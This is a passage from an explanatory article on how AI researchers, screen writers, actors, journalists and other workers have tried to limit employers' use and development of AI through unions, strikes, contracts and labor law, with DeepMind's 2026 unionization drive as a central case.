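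DeepMind's staff have a better chance of striking lawfully if they demand the right to refuse military work, because that concerns their own duties. A strike to make Google cancel its Pentagon contract would mainly concern Google's choice of customers. However, the law has become stricter since 1977, and a dispute must now relate "wholly or mainly" to employment matters. A court might decide that even staff who demanded the right to refuse were mainly objecting to the wars. Google may have no duty to negotiate over that right, though its staff may be allowed to strike for it.

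### What AI researchers can withhold

The clearest display of power by AI workers came in November 2023, after OpenAI's board dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman. More than 700 of about 770 employees threatened to move to Microsoft, which had offered them jobs, and Altman was back within days. The employees had an excellent outside option and nearly all of them acted together, but they used this power to bring back Altman and did not demand limits on what the company was developing.

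DeepMind's organizers think they could exert similar pressure. In *DeepMind Employees Have Leverage* (Steinhorn 2026), two of them and a former colleague argue that Google can't easily replace the London researchers, and that newcomers struggle to catch up because the technology changes so fast. DeepMind has not laid anyone off in years. All three support the union, so they have reason to sound confident. But a lab loses money when it falls behind, since it can charge a premium for a new ability only briefly. DeepMind also had other troubles. Nolan (2026), in *How stalled models, missed deadlines, and staff burnout led to the unraveling*, reported in August that Demis Hassabis was giving up the title of chief executive.

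The main doubt is how long the researchers will stay hard to replace, because AI now writes most of the code at the leading labs. Suppose every researcher at a lab strikes for 30 days. If AI agents can do half of the work, the strike sets the lab back 15 days, and if they can do 90 percent, it sets the lab back three days. But if the agents run out of useful work after a week because nobody is choosing experiments or checking results, the lab loses 23 days, however much code they can write.

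Like the physiotherapist, researchers who decide what to try next may gain power for a while as AI takes over the programming, then lose it when AI can make those decisions too. Some DeepMind employees told Steinhorn that they want a union now, before companies can claim that automation has made researchers replaceable. The Communication Workers Union has proposed "research strikes", in which staff would stop working on core products such as Gemini. A strike in London alone would have less effect because Google has AI researchers elsewhere.

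Individual protest has had smaller effects. Sofia Liguori, a research engineer who had worked on AI for electricity grids, stopped working the day after Google announced the Pentagon deal, using sick leave and holiday. *Google DeepMind Engineer Resigns in Protest of Pentagon Contract* (Biddle, 2026) reports that she resigned in October. Liguori also published DeepMind's employment terms, which barred researchers for life from criticizing the company. According to Steinhorn, DeepMind is now looking to change that clause, including for people who have already signed. The military contracts are still in place.

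Staff who protest without resigning also take a risk. An engineer who handed out leaflets at DeepMind's London offices and urged colleagues to unionize says the company wrongly treated him as having resigned, according to Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *UK AI engineer files legal claim against Google for alleged dismissal*. DeepMind disputes his account.

Axios reported on November 24, 2026 that many employees at Anthropic and OpenAI no longer believed their companies could safely release their strongest internal models. Some thought the problem was fixable, and others wanted training to stop. Staff were also debating whether to keep future models for internal use only. OpenAI responded that new safety requirements could slow its releases, and Anthropic said it might slow down or hold back.

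Employees of AI companies could put more pressure on their employers by withholding work than almost any other workers could, but private doubts have no such effect unless employees act together. They also have strong reasons not to, partly because they receive much of their pay in shares. A researcher with $2 million in company shares would lose $200,000 if a pause in training cut the share price by 10 percent. Competitors might also continue training during the pause.

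### Contracts that limit AI at work

Some workers whose jobs AI threatens have won specific contract terms on its use. In 2023 Hollywood's writers struck for 148 days and its actors for 118. The writers' new contract bars studios from requiring writers to use AI tools. A studio that gives a writer AI-generated material must disclose that AI generated it, and can't use that material to reduce the writer's pay or credit.

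The actors' contract requires a studio to get an actor's consent before making a digital replica, and to pay for using it. If a studio uses the replica to add scenes to a film the actor is working on, it has to pay for the days the actor would otherwise have spent shooting them. If an actor earns $5,000 a day and a replica performs scenes that would have taken four days, the studio owes $20,000. The studio saves on sets and crew but not on the actor's pay, which removes one reason to use a replica. Studios may still be tempted to invent synthetic performers instead, but they have to notify the union and give it a chance to bargain.

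Neither union could stop AI companies from training models on films and scripts. The writers only reserved the right to argue that training on their work was unlawful. Their strike had stopped the studios from making films, but it did not hurt AI companies, which did not employ them. The contracts also ran for only about three years, so both unions had to negotiate again in 2026.

Video game performers struck from July 2024 to summer 2025, mainly over AI. Their agreement lets performers suspend consent to new uses of their digital replicas during a strike. Without that term, a studio could keep generating dialogue in a striking actor's voice, and the actor would gain little bargaining power by refusing to work.

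A contract limits AI only if the union finds out about a breach and can prove it. Politico's agreement with its journalists required management to give 60 days' notice before introducing AI that would materially change their jobs, and to have humans oversee AI used to gather news. In 2024 Politico published AI-written live summaries of the Democratic convention and later sold subscribers a tool that generated policy reports. The union objected, and in late 2025 an arbitrator ruled that management had broken the agreement.

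The ruling shows that such terms are enforceable, but it came more than a year after the convention. Published summaries are also easy to spot, while a writers' union would find it much harder to prove that a studio executive had presented a chatbot's plot as his own.

Unions can also win strong terms on automation without any special right to bargain over it. American dockworkers on the East and Gulf coasts shut their ports for three days in October 2024. They won a raise of about 62 percent over six years, and later a contract that kept a ban on fully automated terminals. Ports have few substitutes, so even a short strike was expensive for many companies. Customers who pay for shipping may bear part of the cost of these terms, as patients or students would if nurses or teachers blocked software that made their services cheaper.

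### Bargaining before employers adopt AI

Many unions want the law to require employers to negotiate before introducing AI, while the plan is still easy to change. In the United States, unionized employers have to bargain over wages, hours and working conditions. The Supreme Court held in 1964 that replacing employees with a contractor's staff could fall under this duty. In 1981 it ruled that an employer closing part of its business had to bargain over the effects, such as severance pay, but not over the decision. Replacing staff with AI resembles the 1964 case when the AI does the same work, but an employer can present it as a change in the business.

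A clear duty to bargain would help unions get information and time. It would not give them a veto, because an American employer that negotiates in good faith and reaches a deadlock can generally impose its final offer. It would also do nothing for the great majority of private-sector workers, who have no union.

In Germany, elected works councils, which represent union and non-union staff alike, must agree before an employer introduces technology that can monitor employees' behavior or performance. Since 2021 they have also had the right to bring in an outside expert, at the employer's expense, when they need to assess AI. Britain's Trades Union Congress proposed a bill in 2024 that would make employers consult unions before using high-risk AI to make decisions about staff. This is a weaker duty than bargaining, since employers would only have to listen.

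Since the end of October 2026, British unions have had a legal right to enter workplaces, which makes it easier to recruit. Employers that keep refusing can be fined up to £500,000. Days after this right took effect, Google agreed to let Prospect, another union, meet its 7,000 British staff in its offices. Stan reports that Prospect wants a say over pay, flexible working and how Google introduces AI. This agenda is more conventional than the DeepMind workers', and the law can force Google to negotiate on some of it.

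The American labor movement has no common position on AI, partly because its members could gain or lose different things. Electricians and other building workers get jobs from data centers, and their unions have generally supported construction. The American Federation of Teachers joined Microsoft, OpenAI and Anthropic in 2025 to set up a $23 million training academy for teachers. The Teamsters, who represent truck drivers, have campaigned for laws requiring a person in self-driving trucks. California's legislature passed such bills in 2023 and 2024, but the governor vetoed both.

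Construction workers could put direct pressure on AI companies by refusing to build data centers, but they would lose wages to protect other people's jobs. Truck drivers have a strong reason to oppose self-driving trucks but no leverage over the companies that train the models. A single labor movement could in principle get construction workers to use their leverage on the drivers' behalf, if the drivers had something to offer in return.

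### Use and development

Most successful campaigns have changed how particular employers use AI, while the companies that develop it have carried on much as before.

| Workers | What they demanded | What they could withhold | What they got |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google staff, 2018 | An end to Project Maven | Goodwill and, for some, their work | Google left the project and promised limits, which it dropped in 2025 |
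| OpenAI staff, 2023 | Their chief executive back | Nearly all of the company's labor | Altman's return within days |
| Hollywood writers and actors, 2023 | Better pay and limits on AI | Scripts and performances | Rules on consent, pay and disclosure, but no ban on training |
| Google staff, April 2026 | No classified military work | Goodwill and, for some, their work | No binding limits |
| DeepMind unions, 2026 | An end to military use and a right to refuse projects | Research, if enough staff join | No recognition as of December 1 |

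Writers and actors bargained with the companies that wanted to use AI and asked for terms those companies could carry out on their own film sets. A limit on AI training is much harder to win through bargaining, because the workers who strike for safer or slower development take on the hardship themselves while everyone benefits. A lab that agrees to a limit also gives its rivals an advantage.

Of these cases, the staff revolt at OpenAI probably had the largest effect on development, because it decided who would run the company. It also shows that AI workers can overturn a decision made at the top of a leading lab when almost all of them agree. So far they have not agreed on a limit to development, and Google's staff could not keep even a limit on use in place for more than seven years.

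A union at DeepMind would not by itself solve the problem of competition between labs. Its organizers hope that British staff at OpenAI and Anthropic will copy their methods, and one told Steinhorn that fear of AI's risk to humanity might start a similar movement in the United States. If workers at all the leading labs made the same demand at once, no company would lose ground to the others by accepting it, but the workers would have to act while the labs still needed them.
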